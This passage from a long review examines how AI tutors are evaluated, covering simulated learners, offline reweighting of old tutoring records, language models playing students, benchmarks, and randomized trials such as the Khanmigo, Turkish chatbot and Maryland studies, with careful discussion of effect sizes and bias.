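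Their other objections are stronger. Nobody knows how many models are enough, and one more could always overturn the result. The scores also depend on a second model, a regression that converts a simulated student's final state into a test score. For the policy that scored 0.85, the predictions had a standard deviation of 0.36, so the regression almost certainly predicted more than full marks for many simulated students. When the researchers switched to a regression that avoids extreme values, the policy that chose the question furthest from mastery fell from first place to fourth under the memory network.

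### The fractions tutor

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill had learned about overconfident simulations through work on their own tutor, which teaches fractions to pupils in grades four and five. Their first experiment compared five policies and found no significant difference in test scores. They then used the matrix to choose a policy for a second experiment.

The new policy gave pupils problems in order of how long earlier pupils had spent on them, quickest first. It skipped any problem whose skills the pupil had probably mastered, according to the Bayesian model with a threshold of 0.9. The comparison policy cycled through three topics and picked problems of a single type at random within each. The learner models predicted that the new policy would raise scores on a 16-point test by 0.31 to 2.23 points, and most predicted a gain of at least one point.

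In the experiment with 220 pupils, those taught with the new policy averaged 7.97 points and the others 8.12. The first group gained slightly more between the tests (1.55 points against 1.32), but the difference was not significant. A trial of this size could easily miss a benefit of 0.3 points but probably wouldn't miss one of 2 points.

The researchers found two likely reasons. First, the pupils differed from those in the old data. Second, all of the models assumed that a problem would take as long as it had before, but earlier pupils had often done the quick problems late in the course, after a lot of practice. When the new policy put these problems first, pupils took much longer over them.

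The models differed on how children learn fractions, but they all included this assumption about time. A matrix can expose only errors on which its models differ, so their agreement did not rule out an error in this assumption.

### Reweighting old decisions

Developers can also estimate a policy's value without a learner model. If the old tutor made some of its decisions at random, its records include students who happened to get what the new policy would have given them.

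Say a tutor randomly gave 80 of 100 students an easy problem and the other 20 a hard one. Afterwards, 40 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 passed a quiz, which is 54 per cent overall. The new policy would give each kind of problem half the time. To estimate its pass rate, the developer gives each record a weight:

weight = chance of the decision under the new policy / chance of the decision under the old policy.

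The weight is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for an easy problem and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for a hard one. The estimated pass rate is therefore

(40 × 0.625 + 14 × 2.5) / 100 = 0.60.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimate is right on average, no matter how people learn, if three conditions hold. The developer has to know how likely the old tutor was to make each of its choices, future students have to resemble past ones, and the old tutor must sometimes have made each choice the new one would make. If the old tutor never gave weak students a hard problem, reweighting the data can't show how they would have done.

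The method becomes unreliable over a whole course because the weights multiply. For example, the old tutor might toss a fair coin before each problem to choose between easy and hard, while the new policy makes one definite choice each time. A student's record is then useful only if every toss matched the new policy's choice, and its weight doubles with each decision. After 12 decisions, only one student in 4,096 matches on average. With records from 1,000 students, there is a 78 per cent chance that none match, and the new policy's estimated pass rate is then zero, however good the policy is. If a single student matches and passes, the estimate is 4,096 / 1,000, or 410 per cent. Such estimates are correct on average over many sets of records, but the developer has only one set.

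Most tutors have more than two options. When the fractions tutor was collecting its first data, it gave pupils 26 introductory activities and then chose at random from 130 others. Only about one pupil in 16,770 would get a particular pair of activities next, in a particular order, and the researchers had records from just over a thousand pupils.

Reweighting has still helped to find policies that worked as intended. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) used it in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* to choose a policy for a game about fractions, then tested the policy on 2,000 real players. The policy beat both a random order and an expert's order, and raised the researchers' measure of achievement by 32 per cent. As mentioned earlier, the policy in this game maximised levels completed rather than learning.

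Researchers can avoid multiplying weights by treating each decision separately. Girard and colleagues do this with their reward for difficulty, counting only the student's response to the exercise just set. The estimates become much more stable, but they leave out any later benefit, such as a review problem helping a student remember something the next week.

Treating decisions separately suits some parts of tutoring better than others. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes policies that choose which kind of help to show a student during practice. After evaluating the policies on old data, the researchers compared them with randomly chosen help in more than 166,000 live practice sessions across six science courses. The learned policies did better on every measure in every course. They improved the rate of correct answers on the next attempt by 5.2 to 15.0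 per cent, depending on the course, and the rate of successful sessions by 1.1 to 4.3 per cent. This is good evidence that results from old data can carry over to new students. However, random help is easy to beat, and all of these outcomes were measured within the practice sessions.

For longer courses, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether students who happened to follow a policy's suggestions more closely had higher final scores. This looser check needs far less data, but it only measures a correlation. Diligent students may do more of what any sensible policy would suggest and also score higher for other reasons.

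Old records can also serve as examples to imitate. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a policy that copies patterns in expert tutoring without using a reward. In a classroom study with 104 students, it did better than a policy that ignored information about the student. Its advantage over a policy trained to maximise a reward was less certain, although that policy had learned from much more data. Students spent significantly longer with the imitating tutor than with the reward-maximising one. The paper treats this as a sign of engagement, but the students may have worked more slowly.

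### Accurate predictions and useful decisions

Many developers skip both methods and choose the learner model that best predicts students' next answers. In *Your model is predictive*, González-Brenes and Huang (2015) tested whether such a model also leads to good decisions about practice. They used about 1.2 million answers from 25,000 students of middle-school mathematics.

They first picked out skills on which, according to their model, students didn't improve with practice. For these skills, the model's predictions depended only on how hard the skill was, not on a student's earlier answers, yet its AUC was still 0.85. Some skills are much easier than others, so knowing which skill a question tests is enough to predict fairly well whether a student will get it right. But a tutor that used these predictions to decide when to stop practice would give students no practice on the easy skills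 and endless practice on the hard ones.

González-Brenes and Huang propose replaying each student's record instead. The replay stops at the point where the model predicts at least a 60 per cent chance that the next answer will be right. The number of problems before that point measures the student's effort, and the share of right answers after it measures the outcome. They used this method to compare two lists of skills for the same questions:

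| Skill list | AUC | Problems per student | Share right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 broad skills | 0.69 | 55.7 | 0.41 |
| 90 narrow skills | 0.74 | 88.1 | 0.36 |

A developer who relied on the AUC would choose the longer list, and the tutor would then set 58 per cent more problems with no sign of better results. In another test, González-Brenes and Huang simulated 500 sets of records for which they could calculate the true effort and outcome. Most of the usual measures of prediction, including the AUC, had little relation to either.

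The replay doesn't show that the shorter list teaches better. The students in the records kept practising after the point where the tutor would have stopped, so their later answers partly reflect practice the tutor would not have given them. A short list can also hide gaps, as with the student who could add fractions only when the denominators were equal. But the comparison is a good reason not to choose a skill list by AUC alone.

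Rollinson and Brunskill point out in *From Predictive Models to Instructional Policies* that different policies need different things from a learner model. A mastery threshold, for example, needs a measure of whether the student has mastered the skill, and a model built to predict the next answer may not supply one.

### Language models as students

Testing a language model tutor requires simulated students that can hold a conversation, so developers usually instruct another language model to play the student. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how closely such models resemble real students. They used 1,911 online conversations in which trained tutors helped middle-school students with mathematics problems, and kept 382 for testing. A model received a real conversation up to some point and wrote the student's next message, which the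 researchers compared with the student's actual message.

The table gives the results for three of the simulated students. All of the measures run from 0 to 1:

| Measure | GPT-4.1, told to act like a student | GPT-4.1 with a summary of the real student | Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of message, such as an answer or a question | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Right or wrong when the real student was | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
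| Same error, when the real student made one | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Similar change in estimated knowledge | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Similar meaning | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Similar wording | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| How well the tutor's real reply fits the message | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The summary in the middle column covered the whole conversation, including the part the model was supposed to predict. Even with this advantage, GPT-4.1 did worse on most measures than a much smaller model trained on real conversations.

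The results for errors are the most worrying. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 without the summary made the same one about one time in 45. It mostly gave right answers, and it scored as high as 0.59 for correctness only because real students were usually right too. A newer model, GPT-5 mini, reasoned before replying and was told how the researchers would score it. It matched the type of the student's message more often (0.58) but the student's error even less often (0.01).

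The models also differed from real students in style. Real students wrote about four words per message. GPT-4.1 wrote about eleven when given an example conversation to follow, and the trained Llama model wrote about two. Each model tended to write the same way whichever student it was simulating, while some of the real students were terse, some talkative and some consistently helpless.

Three people who had taught or tutored mathematics judged a sample of the messages, and their ratings mostly agreed with the automatic ones. Still, predicting a student's exact message is a harder test than a simulator needs to pass. The same student might answer the same question differently on another day, so even a perfect simulator would score below 1. To be useful for training a tutor, a simulated class would only need to make the same mistakes about as often as a real class. The instructed models also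 failed this easier test, because they were right too often, asked for information too often and rarely went off topic.

This casts doubt on some of the training described earlier. Scarlatos and colleagues took the instructions they gave GPT-4.1 in the first column almost unchanged from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, who trained their tutor on a simulated student. A tutor trained this way may rarely meet the mistakes that real students make, and so get little practice diagnosing them. Scores from simulated students are also suspect, because if these students usually give the right answer whatever the tutor does, a bad tutor will score almost as well as a good one.

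Scarlatos and colleagues warn that relying too much on simulated students could make educational tools worse, and recommend testing tutors on real students before widespread use. Their results come from one platform and from models that are no longer the best available, so newer simulated students may be more realistic, but developers would have to check this for each use. Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues list four uses for simulated learners, and discuss separate ways of evaluating them for each: developing theories of learning, comparing ways of teaching, helping to build tutors, and acting as pupils for real students to teach. A simulated learner realistic enough for a trainee teacher to practise on might still be useless for predicting which of two lessons teaches more.

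### Benchmarks for tutors

A benchmark scores the tutor's own responses, so it doesn't need a simulated student. One recent benchmark connects language models to existing tutoring systems that cover 223 kinds of task. It tests whether a model can mark a student's step and supply the next one, as those systems do. In the first evaluation, no model did better than chance at recognising wrong steps, and the models' next steps were right only 52 to 70 per cent of the time.

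Those models are more than a year old, and current ones would very likely do much better. But even a perfect score would mean only that a language model could check a student's steps as well as the Cognitive Tutors did in the 1990s. How much the student learns also depends on when the tutor helps and how much it leaves the student to do.

To find out whether a benchmark predicts learning, researchers would have to score several tutors on it, give each tutor to a different group of students, and compare the tutors' scores with their students' results on an unassisted test. This would be expensive, because each tutor adds only one data point. With five tutors, the correlation between benchmark scores and learning would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

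Without such a check, the choice of measure can determine which tutor looks better. For example, the version of Khanmigo with less guidance from its mathematics checker would have scored better than the previous version on a benchmark that counted how often the tutor gave away answers, but worse on one that rated cognitive engagement.

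## Testing people without the tutor

Simulated students and benchmarks can help a developer discard bad ideas, but only a trial with people can show whether a tutor teaches them anything. In a trial, researchers give the tutor to some people and not to others, then take it away and test everyone. Results from several large trials of language model tutors range from clear gains to a sizeable loss.

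### What each part of a trial rules out

If students who used a tutor average 80 per cent on an in-app quiz at the end of a lesson, and other students average 70, the gap may not reflect any difference in lasting knowledge.

Students who use a tutor may do better because they were better students to begin with. Random assignment rules this out, except for differences that arise by chance, because a student's ability doesn't affect who gets the tutor. Those chance differences tend to be smaller when researchers make more random assignments, but the number of assignments can be far smaller than the number of students. If researchers assign whole classes, a trial with 2,000 students in 30 classes has only 30 random assignments, and one strict marker can shift the result.

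Testing users without the tutor removes any help it gave during the quiz, and delaying the test rules out gains that fade within days. Users may also do well on the quiz just because it resembles the tutor's exercises. An exam written by people who had no part in building the tutor removes this advantage and stops developers from testing only what their tutor teaches best.

A trial can have all of this and still not show which part of a program worked, because that depends on what the comparison group gets. In *The Impact of Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning on Student Performance*, Sanz Ausin, Maniktala and colleagues tested a logic tutor with a learned policy that decided whether students would solve each problem themselves or study a worked example. In autumn 2018, the policy did no better than rules written by an expert. The next spring, the researchers added short messages explaining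 each choice, and students learned more than under the expert's rules. The researchers credit the combination of policy and explanation, but no group got the expert's rules with explanations, so the messages might have helped just as much without the learned policy.

### The older record

VanLehn's 2011 review of the experiments found that human tutors raised test scores by 0.79 standard deviations compared with teaching the same material without tutoring. Systems that respond to each step raised scores by 0.76, and programs that mark only the final answer raised them by 0.31. Many researchers had believed that the gains were 2 standard deviations for human tutors and 1 for intelligent tutoring systems.

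Kulik and Fletcher (2016) then reviewed 50 evaluations of tutoring systems and found a similar median effect of 0.66. The average effect was 0.73 on tests that developers or teachers had written locally, but only 0.13 on standardised tests.

Some of this gap arises because effect sizes divide the gain in scores by how much scores typically vary. A tutor might enable students to answer two more questions correctly. On a short test of just the material it taught, scores might typically vary by 3 points, so the effect is 2/3, or 0.67 standard deviations. On a long standardised test covering a whole year's work, scores might vary by 10 points, so the same two questions amount to only 0.20, even though the students have learned just as much.

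Some of the gap probably reflects learning that doesn't carry over outside the tutor. Corbett and colleagues suspected that students had learned rules that worked only inside their programming tutor, and a test in the tutor's own style could reward such rules. Whatever the cause, a school that buys a tutor to improve its exam results should expect an effect closer to 0.13 than 0.73.

Writers citing this research can easily overlook this distinction. Oreopoulos and Low write that experiments with mathematics software generally find effects of 0.05 to 0.20, and cite Kulik and Fletcher for "comparable averages" among tutoring systems. The averages are comparable on the standardised tests, but not across all 50 evaluations.

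The largest trial of a Cognitive Tutor produced an effect in this lower range. John Pane and colleagues (2014) matched 147 middle and high schools in seven American states into pairs of similar schools, and randomly chose one school in each pair to adopt the algebra program for two years. The others kept their usual algebra course. The program had no detectable benefit in the first year, but in the second it raised scores on a standard algebra exam by about 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move a median student up eight percentile points. The estimate was about the same in middle and high schools, but only the high-school result was statistically significant.

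The schools used the program much as they would have if they had bought it themselves, so the results are good evidence of what a typical buyer gets. If the trial had lasted only one year, researchers would have concluded that the program didn't work.

### Better practice and worse exams

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students one of three kinds of help with mathematics practice. One group had a plain chatbot, built on GPT-4 and similar to ChatGPT. Another had a guarded version, which used guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks (Axios, *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms*, 2024). Students practiced in four 90-minute sessions and then took exams without any AI.

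| | Practice, compared with control | Exam, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Guarded tutor | +127% | No clear difference |

These percentages are relative to the control group's scores. If that group had averaged 30 points out of 100 in both practice and the exam, students with the plain chatbot would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 on the exam, and those with the guarded tutor about 68 and 30.

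The plain chatbot left students worse at solving problems alone, probably because they let it do the work and so missed the practice that the control group got. The other chatbot helped students solve more than twice as many practice problems, but did not leave them measurably better at solving problems alone. A developer who had only the practice scores would conclude that both chatbots were a great success.

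It is less clear why the guarded tutor didn't help. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that students may have disengaged once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them answers. But practice scores more than doubled, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Perhaps the hints were good enough that students could solve each problem without having to remember how they had done it.

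### Two years with Khanmigo

Oreopoulos and Low tested a guarded tutor as part of ordinary lessons. In each of 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who attended daily remedial mathematics sessions practised on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. In the other grades, the sessions continued as before, with a mix of teaching, worksheets and other software. All students took the district's usual mathematics test, MAP, three times a year.

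The program raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year. The estimate was 0.02 for the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 for the second, when students practised more. The difference between the years could be due to chance (p = 0.61). An effect of 0.08 would move a median student to about the 53rd percentile.

Students leave remedial teaching when they improve, which complicated the analysis. By the final term, 40 per cent of the students in the analysis were no longer in the sessions. Dropping them would have removed the students the program had helped most, and compared those it had not helped with an ordinary control group. When the researchers tried this as a check, they found that the remaining Khanmigo students had started the term 0.09 standard deviations behind the remaining controls, twice the gap in the full sample. They therefore kept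 everyone in, including students who no longer used the program.

This makes the average effect smaller than the effect on students who stayed. To estimate the latter, the researchers divided the second-year effect by the share of the time that students spent in the program:

0.084 / 0.61 = 0.14.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, says he wants to anchor on 0.14. That is a reasonable estimate for a student who attends all year, but it adds no evidence, because it comes from the same comparison and is just as uncertain. It is too high if students who left the sessions kept some of the benefit. Most importantly, "participation" here means having a place in the remedial sessions, not talking to Khanmigo.

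Most students rarely talked to Khanmigo. The researchers matched the messages of 563 students from the second year with records of their exercises. Of these, 96 per cent sent it at least one message, but the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically shortly after the page loaded, but the share of sessions with a message didn't detectably change.

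So the gain may have come from the practice. Oreopoulos and Low compared the gain with results from an earlier study of Khan Academy without AI, which used the same test. Each hour of practice in their trial raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. The earlier study found 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used the time best. The plausible range for the new estimate runs from roughly zero to 0.015, which is three times the earlier average. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that Khanmigo added anything, but it can't rule out a large benefit.

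The MAP test was only partly independent of the platform. The district chose it, but Khan Academy used students' MAP scores to select their exercises, so the practice may have suited that test unusually well. Before the trial began, the researchers had also named Tennessee's state exam as a main outcome. That exam has no link to the platform, and its results were still pending in August 2026.

The program may be worthwhile for a school even if the chatbot contributes nothing, because it cost about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations but costs several thousand dollars per student.

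### The same software with and without AI

To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers have to compare the same software with and without it. Oreopoulos and colleagues did this in the same district in March 2026, with more than 6,000 middle-school students and a practice platform called NUMI. Students took a short test a week after a single practice session.

Each student practised one of two sets of topics, but the test covered both, so the unpractised set provides a check. If students with AI had done better on that set too, the likely cause would be a chance difference between the groups.

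While they had AI help, students took longer over each question than students without it and finished about one fewer in the first exercise, but they needed fewer attempts to get back to a right answer after a mistake. On the test a week later, AI had no clear benefit overall. The best result came from students who had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. In that group, those with AI scored about three percentage points higher on the question that matched the first exercise, but no higher on the corresponding question they hadn't practised.

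This result was marginally significant and one of several comparisons, so it may be a fluke. But three points was also roughly the benefit of practising the topic at all. One lesson's practice did so little that even a very good tutor's advantage would have been hard to detect.

The trial also tested the mastery rule by letting half the students move on more freely. The rule raised the share of students who got three in a row right in the first exercise by 29 percentage points. Part of that increase must be because students without the rule could leave before they had a chance to complete a streak. The rule did not clearly raise students' scores a week later, but a company with these results could still truthfully report that its new rule had greatly increased mastery.

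### Lower grades at Maryland

In a University of Maryland study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues recruited 30 instructors with 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add an AI assistant to their course pages. The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected.

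*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, an October 2026 working paper, found that among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a weaker result with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. Participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower within courses. For grades, the abstract gives only the 0.37 figure.

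These effects are large. A fall of 0.37 standard deviations would move a median student to about the 36th percentile. The researchers suggest that the assistant may have displaced activities that help students learn.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40 per cent of those opened it just once. Most of the use came from one or two science courses. The assistant usually did not act as a tutor, because it gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had its tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term. Bartanen argues that a tool so few people used should have had no measurable effect, and that one could reasonably dismiss the findings for this reason alone.

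A rough calculation supports him. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, and 15 per cent did, their grades would have to have fallen by

0.37 / 0.15 = 2.5 standard deviations.

That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 per cent, often after a single conversation. The same calculation for participation gives an absurd 6 standard deviations.

If the assistant did cause the fall, it must therefore have done so mostly through people who never opened it. For example, instructors may have put less effort into their course pages because they expected the assistant to answer questions. I would want direct evidence of that before believing an effect this large.

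Chance is a more ordinary explanation. The trial had thousands of students but only 30 instructors, who mark their own students and decide how many online quizzes to set. If instructors' average grades typically vary by half a standard deviation for reasons unrelated to AI, two random groups of 15 instructors would differ by at least 0.29 standard deviations about one time in nine. Matching instructors by course removes some of this variation, but not differences in how generously they mark. An exam common to all sections, graded by markers who didn't know which students had the assistant, would have been much more convincing.

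Liu and colleagues say their findings concern the assistant as the university introduced it, not more structured tutoring. The result is a poor guide to how an AI tutor affects its users.

### Trials with clear gains

Some trials have found that people learn more with AI, even when it is a plain chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay on it, with or without ordinary AI tools, while supervisors watched in person. Everyone then took a test of facts and concepts without AI, and those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. The gain was still there a week later.

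This is strong evidence of learning, because the trial combined random assignment with unassisted tests and a delay. It conflicts with the Turkish result less directly than it seems to, because a student who asks a chatbot to explain a new topic receives information that will be tested, while one who asks it to solve an equation may only avoid practising. The gains also lasted better among students who used AI mainly for explanations than among those who used it mainly to draft the essay, but students chose how to use it, so this comparison is only suggestive. The quality of the essays they later wrote without AI hardly changed.

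Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found a similar gain of 0.23 among 334 university students who studied for an exam with a textbook. Students who could use the AI tutor throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first, although unrestricted access was the worst condition in Rotter and colleagues' experiment, described earlier.

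AI can also help when a person supervises it. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial with 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15, in which human tutors checked each message from a Google model before pupils saw it. The tutors approved 76 per cent with little or no editing. After help from the model, pupils succeeded on the next, harder topic 66 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent after a human tutor's help and 56 per cent after fixed hints. The researchers reassigned the kind of help each session, so the same pupil could get all three. This makes the comparison of immediate results more precise, but it means the trial can't show what a pupil would gain from a term with one kind of tutor.

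The table sets the main trials side by side:

| Trial | Comparison group | Final test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Tutor, 147 schools | Usual algebra course | Standard algebra exam | +0.20 SD in the second year, none in the first |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Textbooks | Exam without AI | −17% |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | Textbooks | Exam without AI | No clear difference |
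| Khanmigo, 18 schools | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | District's usual test | +0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year |
| NUMI, over 6,000 students | Same software without AI | Short test a week later | No clear gain overall |
| Maryland, 2,379 students | Same or similar courses without the assistant | Instructors' grades | −0.37 SD within courses, −0.29 SD overall |
| Contractor and Reyes, 211 students | Resources without AI | Supervised tests, at once and a week later | +0.27 SD |
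| Fischer and colleagues, 334 students | Textbook only | Exam after studying | +0.23 SD |
| Chung and colleagues, 770 students | Same chatbot, fixed order of problems | Written exam without AI | +0.15 SD |

The results are hard to compare directly because each tutor was tested against a different alternative. Khanmigo was compared with teachers and other software, and the tutor in Fischer and colleagues' experiment with a textbook. The large gains also come from short experiments on a small amount of material, where a test can cover exactly what people have just studied. Going by Kulik and Fletcher's figures, the same tutors would probably have smaller effects on a general end-of-year exam.

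### Keen students and unopened tutors

Companies often have usage figures long before anyone runs a trial, but differences between heavy users and everyone else may not be caused by the product. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports on Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that a district in Arizona introduced to 6,000 middle-school students. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay notes that the regular users may have been more motivated.

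A useless tutor can appear to work if keener students are more likely to use it. Suppose 50 of 100 students are keen and will average 60 on the exam with or without the tutor, while the other 50 will average 50. If 40 of the keen students and 10 of the others use the tutor, its users average 58 and the non-users 52, so the tutor appears to raise scores by six points. Researchers can adjust for earlier test scores, but two students with the same score last year can still differ in how hard they mean to work this year.

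The bias can also run the other way. At Maryland, students with the weakest high-school grades were generally the most likely to use the assistant, so simply comparing users with non-users there could make a helpful tool look harmful. Without random assignment, one can't safely assume that the true effect is smaller than the observed gap, or even that it has the same sign.

Among students with access to Khanmigo, those who chatted with the tutor more often made slightly larger gains. These students had also practised more productively, and the association vanished once the researchers accounted for how many skills each student had mastered on the platform.

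Writers sometimes make such effects sound larger by converting them into months of schooling. According to Barshay, the organisation that commissioned the Goblins study equated 0.11 standard deviations with about three months of learning. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* repeats an estimate that Chung and colleagues' effect of 0.15 standard deviations is worth six to nine months. At the Goblins rate, it would be worth about four months. Scores rise more slowly in later grades, which may justify some of the difference, but these conversions are too loose for comparing tutors.

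People who are given a tutor may not use it. In the two trials in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), American elementary-school pupils had time set aside for an AI reading tutor. Some worked alone, and others had a person beside them to encourage them to continue. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that pupils were supposed to have two 30-minute sessions a week. Among pupils who worked alone, nearly half never used the tutor, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week.

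The helpers increased engagement by 71 to 80 per cent, but this was only one to four extra minutes a week, and it did not raise achievement. The trials can't show whether the tutor teaches reading, because hardly anyone used it for long enough. They do show that a school would probably be disappointed if it bought the tutor because of results from pupils who followed the plan.

Large totals hide the same problem. Khan Academy reports 108 million interactions with Khanmigo, but the median student could still be ignoring it after most mistakes. Even the share of students who use a tutor as much as recommended depends on how much the company recommends. Half of the Arizona students solved two problems a week on Goblins, but only 6 per cent used it for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for educational software.

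A randomised trial avoids the bias by comparing everyone who was offered the tutor with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it, but low use then pulls the average effect towards zero. If a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.30 and a fifth of students use it, the average effect in the trial will be only 0.06. A school deciding whether to buy the tutor needs the smaller number, unless it has a plan for getting more students to use the tutor. The larger number matters more to a student who intends to use it every day.

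### Stanford's review of 52 studies

In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (March 2026), Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues found 20 studies with strong causal evidence on AI in education. In a November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University counted 52. Of these, 42 tested AI for students and 12 tested AI for teachers (two tested both). The update covers papers published up to June 2026 and leaves out the Khanmigo and Maryland trials.

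The researchers conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, though neither use has consistent effects. One positive result came from a trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone. Teachers used a Google tutor in half of the mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. Pupils also worked in pairs and had class discussions, so the tutor may not account for the whole gain.

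The March review found guarded tutors more promising than plain chatbots, but the newer studies make this less certain. In one experiment, 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5. Those who got the right answer and an explanation at once scored higher on the later test than those who got encouragement and hints first. Among 241 German pupils, a chatbot with added prompts about learning strategies did no better than the ordinary version. Withholding answers may help only if the tutor offers something good instead and students would otherwise have copied the answer without thinking.

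Students' opinions of a study method did not match how much they learned from it. In a study of 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15, those who took notes on a text, with or without a chatbot, remembered and understood more than those who used only the chatbot. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. In another experiment, biology students rated a text-only AI tutor as easier and more engaging than searching a textbook, but the group that used it had the lowest scores.

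One study looked for harm from AI without knowing which students had used it. It analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a mathematics platform, from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Some problems were text that a student could paste into a chatbot, while others relied on graphs that were harder to enter. After the release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of answering the text problems correctly fell by about 25 per cent relative to the graph problems. The study wasn't a randomised trial, but it is hard to think of another reason why students would get worse at just the problems a chatbot could easily do for them.

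Walker and colleagues sort the studies by finding without averaging the results, so readers need to consider the size of each study. Several that found no benefit had 50 participants or fewer. With two groups of 25, a simple comparison of scores will reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. Every effect in the table above is smaller than that, so a finding of "no significant difference" in such a study is nearly uninformative.

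Most of the studies took place in universities, and only five of those on AI for students were in American schools. They also followed students only briefly. The longest delay before a test that the review's summary mentions is 45 days, in an experiment with 85 Brazilian business students who had prepared a presentation about AI. Students who used ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on the presentation, while those who used traditional resources spent 5.8 hours. The ChatGPT group scored lower on a surprise test of the concepts, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught up by studying for the 2.6 hours they saved.
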